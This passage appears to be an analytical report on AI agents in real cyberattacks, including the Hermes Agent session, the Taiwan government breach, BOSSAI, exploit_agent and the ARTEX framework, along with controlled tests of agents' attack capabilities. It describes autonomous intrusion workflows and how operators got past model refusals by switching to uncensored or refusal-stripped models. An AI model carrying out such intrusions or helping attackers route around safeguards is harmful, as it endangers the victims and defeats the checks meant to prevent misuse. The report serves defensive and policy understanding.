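Incident responders could come closest to estimating how often attackers use agents this way, because they examine each intrusion in detail. Mandiant, for instance, could sort its investigations into those with clear traces of an agent, those with possible traces and those with none, and publish the totals with its annual figures. The totals would still leave out victims who never notice a break-in or can't afford an investigation. The number of clear cases would also be a minimum, because an agent running on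 the attacker's own computer may leave no traces that distinguish it from a fast and well-organised person.

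## What attackers' own servers revealed

Incident responders often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent chose a command, because any agent would have run on the attacker's computer. But attackers rent servers to run their agents, store their tools and receive stolen data, and some secure them so badly that anyone who finds the address can browse the files.

In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io found three open folders on a server in Hong Kong while an agent was still exploring the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. According to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, the files included web shells, stolen passwords and cookies from active login sessions. These files indicated that the operator had got into several of the ministry's systems.

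### What the files can and can't show

The most useful files are the agent's session logs, which can include the operator's instructions, the agent's actions and the model's reasons for them. The agent's settings can also show whether it has to ask a person to approve its steps, which Sysdig couldn't determine for the JADEPUFFER agent. The agent at the Thai ministry ran in a mode that skips approval requests.

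The files are rarely complete, because attackers delete some, keep others elsewhere or turn off logging. They also come from attackers careless enough to expose them, so they are a poor guide to the way well-organised groups use agents.

VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reports that one operator ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. The article also calls the 66 operations "intrusions", but some may have failed.

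An attacker's log may record successes that never happened, because a scanning tool can misreport an ordinary reply as a break-in and a model can invent a result. Cisco's research group Talos dealt with this problem when it examined 6,360 files from a server belonging to UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group. Chen (2026) explains in *Countering AI with AI* that Talos first used ordinary scripts to match attack tools with their output and to separate confirmed events from those that a scanner had only reported. Language models then summarised the results, and researchers checked the summaries against the original files.

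The group's target lists and scans covered 656,857 systems, but it had few confirmed successes. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* lists three methods that worked, on 24, 18 and 19 servers respectively. That is at most 61 servers, or fewer than one in 10,000 of the systems, and the group's other methods added few more. All three methods used flaws that software makers had already fixed. The group also spent ten days trying to break an encryption key and failed.

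The group UAT-10147 used AI to help write and adapt attack scripts, but much of the activity on the server was conventional mass scanning. Talos found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 files. That count is less certain than the count of break-ins. Chen warns that judgements about AI authorship carry a higher risk of unsupported inference.

### The Hermes Agent session of May 7, 2026

Unit 42 got an unusually full view of another operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai in southern China, because the operator's own agent exposed the server. When the operator sent it an order through Telegram, the agent started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. This put keys, target lists, tool settings and session logs on the internet.

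The agent combined DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that gave the model a command line and reusable instructions. It could also search FOFA, a catalogue of internet-connected systems. Unit 42 recovered the operator's initial task for the May 7 session but no later input.

The agent first targeted Langflow. It found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA and identified only one as vulnerable. Its attack on that server failed because the flaw could be exploited only with certain settings, which the server didn't have. The agent noted that the attack probably wouldn't work on any of the 84 and decided to look for a more common product.

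The agent then compared how widely people used ten families of software and looked through popular exploit code published that year. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, because FOFA listed 647,017 installations, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 Chinese servers, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in. One of the three servers had forms, but they all required a login. A scan of more than 50 other servers found no usable form either, and the recovered log ends there.

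The agent's judgement was uneven. It sensibly gave up on Langflow, whereas a script written for Langflow could not have switched to another target. But it favoured n8n partly because 258 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the exploit. It took this as a sign that attackers used the exploit widely, though stars mostly show that developers are interested. The agent also didn't notice that the exploit needed an open form until it had found vulnerable servers, which it could have learned from the exploit code before choosing n8n.

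Unit 42 concludes that the operator had a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". The session suggests that the agent was autonomous in the stages it attempted, since it chose the product, the exploit and the individual servers, and Unit 42 found no sign that a person helped. But the session doesn't show that the capability was end-to-end, because the agent never got into a system and so never reached credential theft, lateral movement or exfiltration.

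Unit 42 also argues that the agent failed narrowly, since servers with weaker settings would have let it in. That is true, but the agent didn't find any, so the log doesn't show how common they are. The claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting work in minutes seems overstated. A simple script can check the versions of 40 servers in seconds, and a person could probably have chosen n8n within a day.

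### The same operator's manual attacks

All the operator's confirmed successes came from attacks that Unit 42 classes as manual. The operator searched for targets, ran custom scanning programs and exploited the flaws directly. At three organisations, this let the operator steal data from the memory of Citrix NetScaler devices, which many companies use for remote access. The operator also ran commands on 11 Marimo notebooks and tried to take control of nine web servers and three systems for remote connections.

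The operator focused much more on one target, a government body in Malaysia, than on the rest. He or she returned to it over several days, refined the attack and used a proxy to hide the attack's origin. The agent, by contrast, had picked its Chinese targets indiscriminately.

The operator may have used AI even for the "manual" work. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where the exploits were developed, and Unit 42 considers it notable that those folders overlap with the successful attacks. The operator had turned off local storage of Codex's responses, and Unit 42 recovered no conversations. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules. OpenAI had also disabled an account that it believes is linked to the campaign.

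Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. The operator's Claude Code history consisted of connection tests and similar trivial requests. Price or convenience may also have mattered, since the operator had set up several other Chinese models.

The total number of victims is unknown. The operator tried to exploit over 460 targets across both kinds of attack, but Unit 42 also saw signs of a batch attack whose list of hosts the operator had deleted.

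### The Taiwanese government network

Two months after that session, a group of agents built partly on Hermes got much further. The Israeli company Dream recovered an archive of about 1,400 files describing an attack on an Asian government, which other sources soon identified as Taiwan's. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the attack came in 12 waves from July 1 to July 4, 2026.

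The operator had combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent platform. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own target or technique. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, cracked the passwords of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. When a method failed, they switched to another without being told to (Paganini, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*). They also evaluated each round of attacks and tried to improve the next, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*.

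The human operator's role is much less clear. Somebody built the system and presumably chose the portal. Paganini reports "minimal human oversight", which still means some oversight, and OODA Loop refers to "near- and fully-autonomous" attacks. The attack came in twelve waves over four days, so the operator had many chances to read the results and redirect the agents, and even one short message before each wave could have changed the course of the attack.

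Reports also differ on how far the agents got. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the operation moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the agents stole the personnel records from the justice ministry but only scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. A scan can be done from outside, so it doesn't mean that anyone got in. Al-Monitor's more modest account is safer to rely on, since "moved into" could be a loose description of a scan.

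Unlike most cases security companies have reported, this one has some official confirmation. Taiwan's digital ministry said that attackers had used AI agents against government websites and that it had detected the attacks in July. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, the authorities began issuing alerts on July 20, 16 days after the last wave. The detailed figures and the claim of full autonomy, however, come from Dream.

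Dream did not name a group. Many reports describe the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers, and OODA Loop describes the operator as Chinese-speaking. The ministry said it had identified the source but did not disclose it, and according to Al-Monitor, the ministry's statement did not mention China. The operator's language is weak evidence of government involvement, especially since people in Taiwan also speak Chinese.

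### BOSSAI's twelve agents

*BOSSAI* (2026), by the security company Acronis, describes how one person in Taiwan used a system of 12 AI agents, also called BOSSAI, against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems, online shops, gambling sites and Taiwan's emergency services.

Some of the agents built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for flaws and attacked, though their roles sometimes overlapped. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services providers, where the attacker stole medical and other personal data. For most of the hundreds of targets, the evidence supports only an attempted break-in.

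The operator had trouble finding models that would do the work. Commercial models helped to build the system, but they repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator eventually used models that had been modified to remove these refusals, running them on private hardware. These models were less capable, made many mistakes and produced more output than one person could easily check.

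This suggests that refusals can make an attack less effective even when they don't stop it. Refusals don't affect every attacker equally, though. DeepSeek worked through the whole May session without a recorded refusal, and several groups in Anthropic's reports got Claude to carry out large parts of their intrusions.

The operator also told the agents not to bother their user and, in Acronis's view, gave them too much freedom. As a result, the agents skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classified them as out of scope. A person reviewing the agents' decisions would probably have noticed the missed targets.

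Acronis is less sure about the motive. It suggests in its summary that the operator wanted to compromise as many organisations as possible and presumably make money from them, but its introduction refers to "persistent espionage campaigns". The targets fit the first explanation better because they include gambling sites, which would be of little use to a spy.

### exploit_agent

Google's evidence for exploit_agent, which automatically turned published patches into attacks, also came from an exposed server. The files included data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had planted, which suggests the operator wanted to keep control of at least some of the websites.

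Google has not named a group or a state, and its attribution to Russian speakers is based on comments in the code. One comment labels a set of keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", according to Markovic. Another is an instruction to enter keys "right here, not in the chat" (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). That sounds like an AI coding assistant addressing its user. If so, the comment was probably in Russian because the user had been writing in Russian. This is reasonable evidence of the user's language, but Russian speakers live in many countries, and an attacker could ask an assistant for Russian comments to mislead investigators.

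The evidence for French targets is the victim data, and *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) refers cautiously to traces that suggest such targeting. Because exploit_agent analyzes popular software used by websites worldwide, an unrestricted system would probably find victims in many countries. The concentration of victims in France suggests that someone restricted the targets, unless the server held only part of the stolen data.

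Google's claim that no human took part is well supported for the step from patch to exploit. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google as saying that the agents compare code, find flaws and develop exploits "without human intervention". This is believable because Riley reports that researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print management software within a day of their disclosure.

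The claim is much weaker for a whole intrusion. A complete log from a new patch to stolen data, with no operator messages in between, could settle the matter, but the published accounts describe no such log. They report the system's design and that stolen data was on the same server, but the operator could have stolen some of that data by running the other scripts by hand. The word "pilot" also suggests an early trial, so exploit_agent may not have carried out many of the break-ins.

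Lazzaroni writes that human intervention was limited, which fits the evidence better than Otto's description of an attack with no human at any stage.

### Which attack was the first?

Several companies have announced a first, but they count different things. The table compares their claims with what people did in each case.

| Attack | What the company calls a first | What ran without a person | What people did |
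|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic: first reported espionage campaign that AI orchestrated | Most work between approvals | Picked targets and approved break-ins |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Sysdig: first documented agentic ransomware | Apparently every stage after the setup | Chose the victim and provided the servers |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Dream: first fully autonomous, end-to-end attack on a government | Mapping, password theft and copying of records | Built the system; role between waves unknown |
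| exploit_agent, announced November 2026 | Google: first automated discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human | The steps from patch to exploit | Set up the system; may have chosen targets and continued after the break-in |

All four claims could be true at once because they set different conditions. Anthropic's claim requires the least of the agents, since "orchestrated" leaves room for people to approve important steps. Sysdig's and Dream's claims require the agents to run the attack once it has started, but not to choose the victim. Google's claim covers a narrower part of the intrusion and allows no human involvement in that part.

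The claims have also become stronger as others repeated them. Lagonsin calls the Taiwan case one of the first of its kind. Paganini writes that it "looks like" the first fully autonomous attack on a government. SecureWorld puts "First Confirmed" in its headline, but Taiwan's ministry confirmed that the attackers used agents, not that the agents worked without people.

The Jerusalem Post reports that before exploit_agent, no known AI model could carry out an attack without human input. It cites Politico, which said only that models "often" needed skilled hackers to guide them or correct their mistakes. Dream had announced its case three months earlier, and if the agents in that case were as autonomous as Dream claims, The Jerusalem Post's statement is wrong.

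In September, after Dream's announcement, Google cautioned that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline. This doesn't show that Dream was wrong. Google's analysts may have thought people guided the agents in Taiwan, or they may have meant only attacks they had observed themselves.

The order also depends on whether a failed attack counts. The Hermes Agent session came before both JADEPUFFER and the Taiwan intrusion, and its agent had more freedom in choosing targets than the JADEPUFFER agent. It has a good claim to be first if an agent only has to pick its own targets and attack them without further instructions, but not if the agent must also break in. No published case yet clearly documents an agent that chose its own victims, broke into their systems and stole their data without any human help.

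## Security-testing frameworks turned to attack

The operators behind BOSSAI and the attack on Taiwan built their own systems. Other attackers use software that security professionals developed to test networks with the owner's permission. The most widely deployed is ARTEX, an open-source framework from China, which criminals and spies were using within months of its release in July 2026.

### Why testers and attackers want the same software

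Companies hire security professionals to try to break into their networks, a practice called penetration testing. The two sides first agree which systems the testers may attack and how far they may go. A vulnerability scanner is cheaper, but it mostly looks for signs of a flaw, such as an old version number, and raises many false alarms. A tester tries to use the flaw and can show what an attacker could reach through it, for example by finding a password on a forgotten web server and using it to get into the customer database.

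Skilled testers are expensive, so many companies hire them once a year or never, while their networks change all the time. The imaginary oven company might set up a new file store in March, leave the default password in place and not learn of the problem until a tester finds it in November. An agent could find it the night the store was set up and check again after every later change.

A penetration test and an intrusion involve much the same work until someone steals or damages something. The owner's consent makes the test legal, but testing software has no reliable way to check for consent and runs against whatever targets the operator enters.

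Like other attack frameworks, ARTEX has a planning agent that divides the operator's objective among worker agents, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). The workers use ordinary security-testing tools and keep a shared record of systems, weaknesses and progress. The operator chooses which external language model to use.

The software around the model may matter more than the choice of model, and Anthropic expects this software to become the main difference between attackers. It cites GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale although it used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. An attacker who downloads ARTEX avoids much of the work that GTG-1002 had to do to build its own framework.

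Attackers had used a testing framework before ARTEX. In June 2026, testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described an attacker using a multi-agent testing framework alongside Hexstrike in the campaign against Asian technology firms. The framework automatically searched for flaws and checked whether they were real.

### ARTEX and the South Korean breaches

A developer who uses the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July. Its purpose was to help organisations find weaknesses in their networks, according to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In September, ARTEX won a Chinese competition for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems. Attackers had been using it since at least August, according to an FBI notice summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026).

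ARTEX became widely known through a series of breaches at South Korean financial companies, which came to light on September 30. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, reports that the attacks hit seven companies and exposed the information of more than 67,000 people. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, puts the number of people at 68,000 or more.

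Less than half of those people were customers of the big banks. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). If those figures are complete, about 42,000 people were customers of the other four companies. Shinhan's exposed data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which would help a fraudster pose as a lender.

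The evidence that the attacker used ARTEX comes partly from the attacker's servers, some of which displayed the Chinese title of ARTEX's console, the web page from which an operator controls the agents. CrowdStrike also reported that the attacker, an unidentified person it believes speaks Chinese, used AI-powered tools between late September and early October (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker used Claude as well as ARTEX.

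The consoles don't show which break-ins the agents carried out or how closely a person directed them. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said only that there were signs that agents had taken part in at least some of the attacks. Smalley calls the breaches the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That is doubtful, because the victims of GTG-2002, the criminal who used Claude Code in 2025, already included a financial institution.

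After the news from South Korea, the developer's side added a ban on malicious use to ARTEX's guidelines. On October 8, the developer removed the code from GitHub. In a statement quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and said ARTEX would become closed-source.

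### Espionage after the withdrawal

Nine days later, CrowdStrike's analysts saw attacks begin from a single ARTEX server against organisations in at least 14 countries. They attribute the campaign to Vapor Panda, their name for a group with links to China. The group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

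The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). It got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, probably broke into a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. One operation targeted 19 American organisations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

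The evidence that the group used agents is stronger here than in the South Korean case, because the server intermittently exposed the group's files and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. CrowdStrike is still the only source for the attribution and the list of victims. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news article about it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

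### The FBI notice

On November 13, the FBI warned organisations about ARTEX. Its notice covers the South Korean breaches and an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which gave the attacker access to more than 2,250 tenants. A backup provider needs access to its customers' data, so an attacker who breaks into one can reach many organisations without attacking each of them. gHale's summary doesn't give the number of tenants whose data the attacker took.

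According to gHale, the FBI also reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access means administrator rights or something close to them, and an attacker who has it may still have to find and copy the data. Cox describes the FBI's finding more broadly, as a complete hack in a few hours, but gHale's narrower wording is safer to rely on.

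Running the agents is cheap enough for even a small criminal group. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports AI costs of up to $1,500 for some campaigns, not counting the operator's time and probably the rented servers. But the results can be disappointing. The headline of Antipov (2026), *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, sums up research by the security company Check Point as 36 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and three useful certificates.

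Most of the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems in the FBI notice used Chinese models, most commonly DeepSeek's Flash models. These are capable and fairly cheap, and in the FBI's view they have no observable safeguards against this kind of work.

The FBI doesn't sell security products, so its warning usefully supports the claim that attackers use ARTEX on a large scale. It is less useful as a check on individual numbers, because some appear to come from other people's work. For example, the notice attributes its figure of over 1,600 exposed consoles to researchers, and Check Point had published a count of 1,608 a week earlier.

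### How many systems run ARTEX

Several companies have searched the internet for ARTEX consoles and counted them. Check Point published its count in *Inside ARTEX* (2026), and Censys, which maps internet-connected systems, published its own in *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026). A later count, by the security company Intezer, appears in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), an article in The Hacker News.

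| Company | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Published November 5 | Computers with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Published November 5 | Systems that had hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Published November 5 | Those still live and open to the public | 1,608 |
| Intezer | June 1 to November 24 | Internet addresses that had an exposed console | 8,427 |
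| Intezer | Last week of that period | Consoles online | About 4,200 |

Check Point's larger number includes 949 systems that had hosted ARTEX but were no longer live and publicly accessible at the time of its research. Intezer searched records of what servers show to visitors, looking for the small icon that every version of the console displays. It counted addresses, so a console that moved to another server appears twice. Both methods miss consoles behind a firewall.

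None of these is a count of attacks. Intezer acknowledges that many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and half stayed reachable for eight days or less, so some owners may only have been trying the software. One console can also be used against a great many targets, as Vapor Panda's was. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of more than 1,400 exposed installations were used alongside other malicious tools. Such combined use is a better sign of criminal activity, although professional testers use many of the same tools as attackers.

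Check Point has more direct evidence of what some operators were doing because it studied activity from inside their consoles. It found that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to look for flaws and exploit them, often with very little human involvement. This supports the claim that attackers use ARTEX with little supervision, but it doesn't show what share of the 2,557 systems attackers controlled.

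### CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and CAIRN

CyberStrikeAI is another open-source testing tool. Early in 2026, attackers used it in a campaign against FortiGate devices, which companies place between their networks and the internet. In October it turned up on an exposed server that TrendAI, the enterprise security business of Trend Micro, was investigating.

On that server, CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The workflow ran from reconnaissance to exfiltration and a written report, and the system could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. TrendAI found that the system had subjected at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, to "validation activity". The term normally means testing whether a suspected weakness is real, so the organisations were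 targeted but not necessarily breached. There was a report on each, in the same format and with an index of evidence, much like the report a client gets after a penetration test.

The number of agents is a poor indicator of the damage. TrendAI examined two other servers used against Japanese targets, and a person did most of the work in both cases. One attacker, who used a language model for planning and developing tools, got into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, Windows credentials and email data. The other was an experienced operator who used AI only to write tools and scripts and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that they still look for poorly secured systems.

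PentAGI has a web interface that shows the agents' path through a network as a diagram. Cisco Talos found more than 700 installations that anyone could reach over the internet. CAIRN is a similar multi-agent framework, and Google's analysts have seen attackers use both.

Cisco Talos reports having seen such frameworks automate the full attack chain, but also predicts that they will probably develop autonomous lateral movement and exfiltration, both of which are part of a full intrusion. The first statement may refer only to the stages up to the break-in. CyberStrikeAI's workflow included exfiltration, but this does not prove that the agents completed that stage against a real victim.

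### The dispute over open release

Security professionals have argued for decades about whether to publish tools that can break into computers. Supporters point out that small companies, charities and local governments can rarely afford regular penetration tests, and that a free framework lets them test themselves. Anyone can inspect open code for hidden functions and adapt it to an unusual network. Defenders can also study it to learn what traces it leaves. The security company ReversingLabs, for instance, analysed 184 operators' copies of ARTEX from 11 versions.

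They can also argue that attackers will get such software anyway. GTG-1002 and the operators of BOSSAI and exploit_agent, for example, had their own systems. This argument is getting stronger as coding assistants improve, but it is weaker for attackers who lack the skill or patience to build and maintain a system with dozens of cooperating agents, even with help.

Opponents worry most about attackers with little technical skill. The FBI warns in its notice that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and Cisco Talos also expects such frameworks to reduce the skill attackers need. President Lee drew the same conclusion from the bank breaches, telling reporters that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills".

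The published cases don't yet prove that point. Vapor Panda is an espionage group that presumably had skilled people before ARTEX existed. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker in South Korea, so their skill is unknown. The cases are better evidence that ARTEX lets attackers work on more targets at once.

Defenders also benefit less than they could from free testing frameworks, because a company has to run the software, read the results and repair what it finds. The organisations most likely to have an old server with a known flaw often have nobody to do this, while an attacker can run the same software against all of them. The FBI notes that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems on the edges of a network. A careless owner may not learn of these systems until after a break-in.

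A fair comparison of ARTEX's benefit and harm would need a count of the flaws that system owners have found and fixed with it. The published research contains no such count, and companies seldom announce that they fixed a weakness. The harm is easier to document, so it probably gets too much weight in the debate. Even so, attackers obtained 67,000 people's financial data and access to 2,250 tenants, which is serious harm from a program that had been public for less than four months.

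Autumn-27's move to a closed-source version suggests a compromise, in which a seller can check who its customers are, keep records and cut off anyone who attacks a stranger. But charging for software doesn't by itself keep criminals out. The FBI found that a paid edition of ARTEX also remained in use after the withdrawal, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

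### What the withdrawal of ARTEX achieved

Intezer counted 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after Autumn-27 removed the code. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. An English translation appeared on the day of the removal, and by late November users had copied it more than 6,900 times.

The Hacker News article presents this as the opposite of the withdrawal's intended effect. The withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but the numbers don't show that it caused the increase. Intezer found 831 consoles from before October 8, and most of them must have appeared in September or early October because there had been so few in August, so use was already growing quickly. The competition and the bank breaches had also made ARTEX famous just before the developer withdrew it, and that publicity would have attracted criminals,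 researchers and professional testers even if the original had stayed online.

By then, other people had the code and could legally or practically ignore the developer's wishes. Cox asked several people who continued to distribute it about requests to take it down. One answer apparently became the title of a newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026).

After the withdrawal, the original author stopped updating the public version, so anyone who wants improvements has to use the paid edition or strangers' copies. Those copies can be risky. The FBI found a backdoor in one that could give its maker access to the user's system. Criminals run that risk too, but professional testers have more to lose because their computers may hold a client's passwords and a list of the weaknesses in the client's network.

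Removing the code in August might have worked better, because ARTEX had few users then. Attackers had already begun to misuse it, but there is no public evidence that the developer knew this before the South Korean breaches. Even after an earlier removal, anyone with a saved copy could have published the code again.

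## What agents can do in controlled tests

Published accounts of real attacks leave out most failures, because attackers have no reason to disclose them and security companies seldom write about an intrusion that stopped at the first server. Researchers who run a controlled test know how much help the agent gets and can repeat the attack to see how often it fails, which outsiders can't do for the JADEPUFFER attack or exploit_agent.

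### A ransomware prototype and a live network

New York University's ransomware prototype, PROMPTLOCK, dates from August 2025 and now mainly shows how quickly the tests have become harder. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested it with two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They prepared 30 sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and hid ten sensitive files in each set. The program used the model to find those files, decide whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, write the code to do so, and write a ransom note.

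The smaller model found 63 percent of the sensitive files and the larger one 69 percent. The smaller model ran encryption on the company server in 80 percent of attempts and the larger one in 90 percent, but the smaller model used the encryption method correctly in only one of eight successful runs. Some errors of this kind could make the files unrecoverable. The researchers estimated that a complete run cost about $0.70.

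The test had no human baseline and no defenders, and it covered only the last part of an intrusion. The researchers put the program on each machine themselves, fixed the order of the phases, and left out lateral movement. Ten months later, the JADEPUFFER agent completed most of the earlier stages as well.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test on a live network of about 8,000 machines at a large university. Ten professional testers, each paid $2,000, had up to ten hours to find weaknesses. The researchers compared them with six existing agents and with ARTEMIS, their own multi-agent framework. They ran ARTEMIS twice, each time with a different combination of models, and counted the first ten hours of each run.

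The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them real. The ranking doesn't depend much on the researchers' scoring formula, which could have favoured one side by rewarding technically difficult findings. ARTEMIS would still have come second by severity alone, and third by the number of real weaknesses.

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and only six of its 11 findings were real. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional. Both versions used models that are now more than a year old.

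The software around the model greatly affected its score. GPT-5 scored 53 points in ARTEMIS, 39 in OpenAI's Codex and 19 in an older research framework called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task. These results support Anthropic's expectation that frameworks will become the main difference between attackers.

ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person with a web browser would not. It reported that default passwords had worked when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious weakness that 80 percent of the professionals found through a graphical remote-control page. But both versions got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. For four of the weaknesses ARTEMIS missed, its main difficulty was noticing them, not exploiting them. When the researchers later gave it hints, it found each at least once.

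The network was real, but the university's security staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test on its own research platform. One model combined five steps to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, which AISI says cost less than £150. The institute's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

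### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI uses two of its practice networks to test whether a model can carry an attack through many stages. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

The first two results in the table come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the next two from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the last from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. Each model had ten attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

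| Model | Published | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Not given |

An agent that fails to finish an intrusion can still complete many of its steps. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

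Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but too few to rank similar models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Opus 5 may therefore be no better than the newer Mythos Preview, and AISI describes their performance as comparable.

A failure may also mean that the model ran out of tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing they were allowed to use added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. This matters for real attacks because criminals who run models on stolen keys have little reason to limit how much computing they use.

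Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network. The agent starts inside, nobody is watching for it, and it faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker already has access to. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI agents that monitor and defend the network during the attack. Without these defenders, the attacking agents succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the scenario.

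### Results for the models of late 2026

Some of these tests are already too easy for the newest models. OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest practice network, though SecurityWeek gives no success rate for them. Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to attack computer systems, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra completed multi-stage attack scenarios in 59 percent of attempts on average, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, does not give the number of attempts, the cost or a human baseline.

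Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It solved no challenges in the hardest group and did not break into any fully hardened target.

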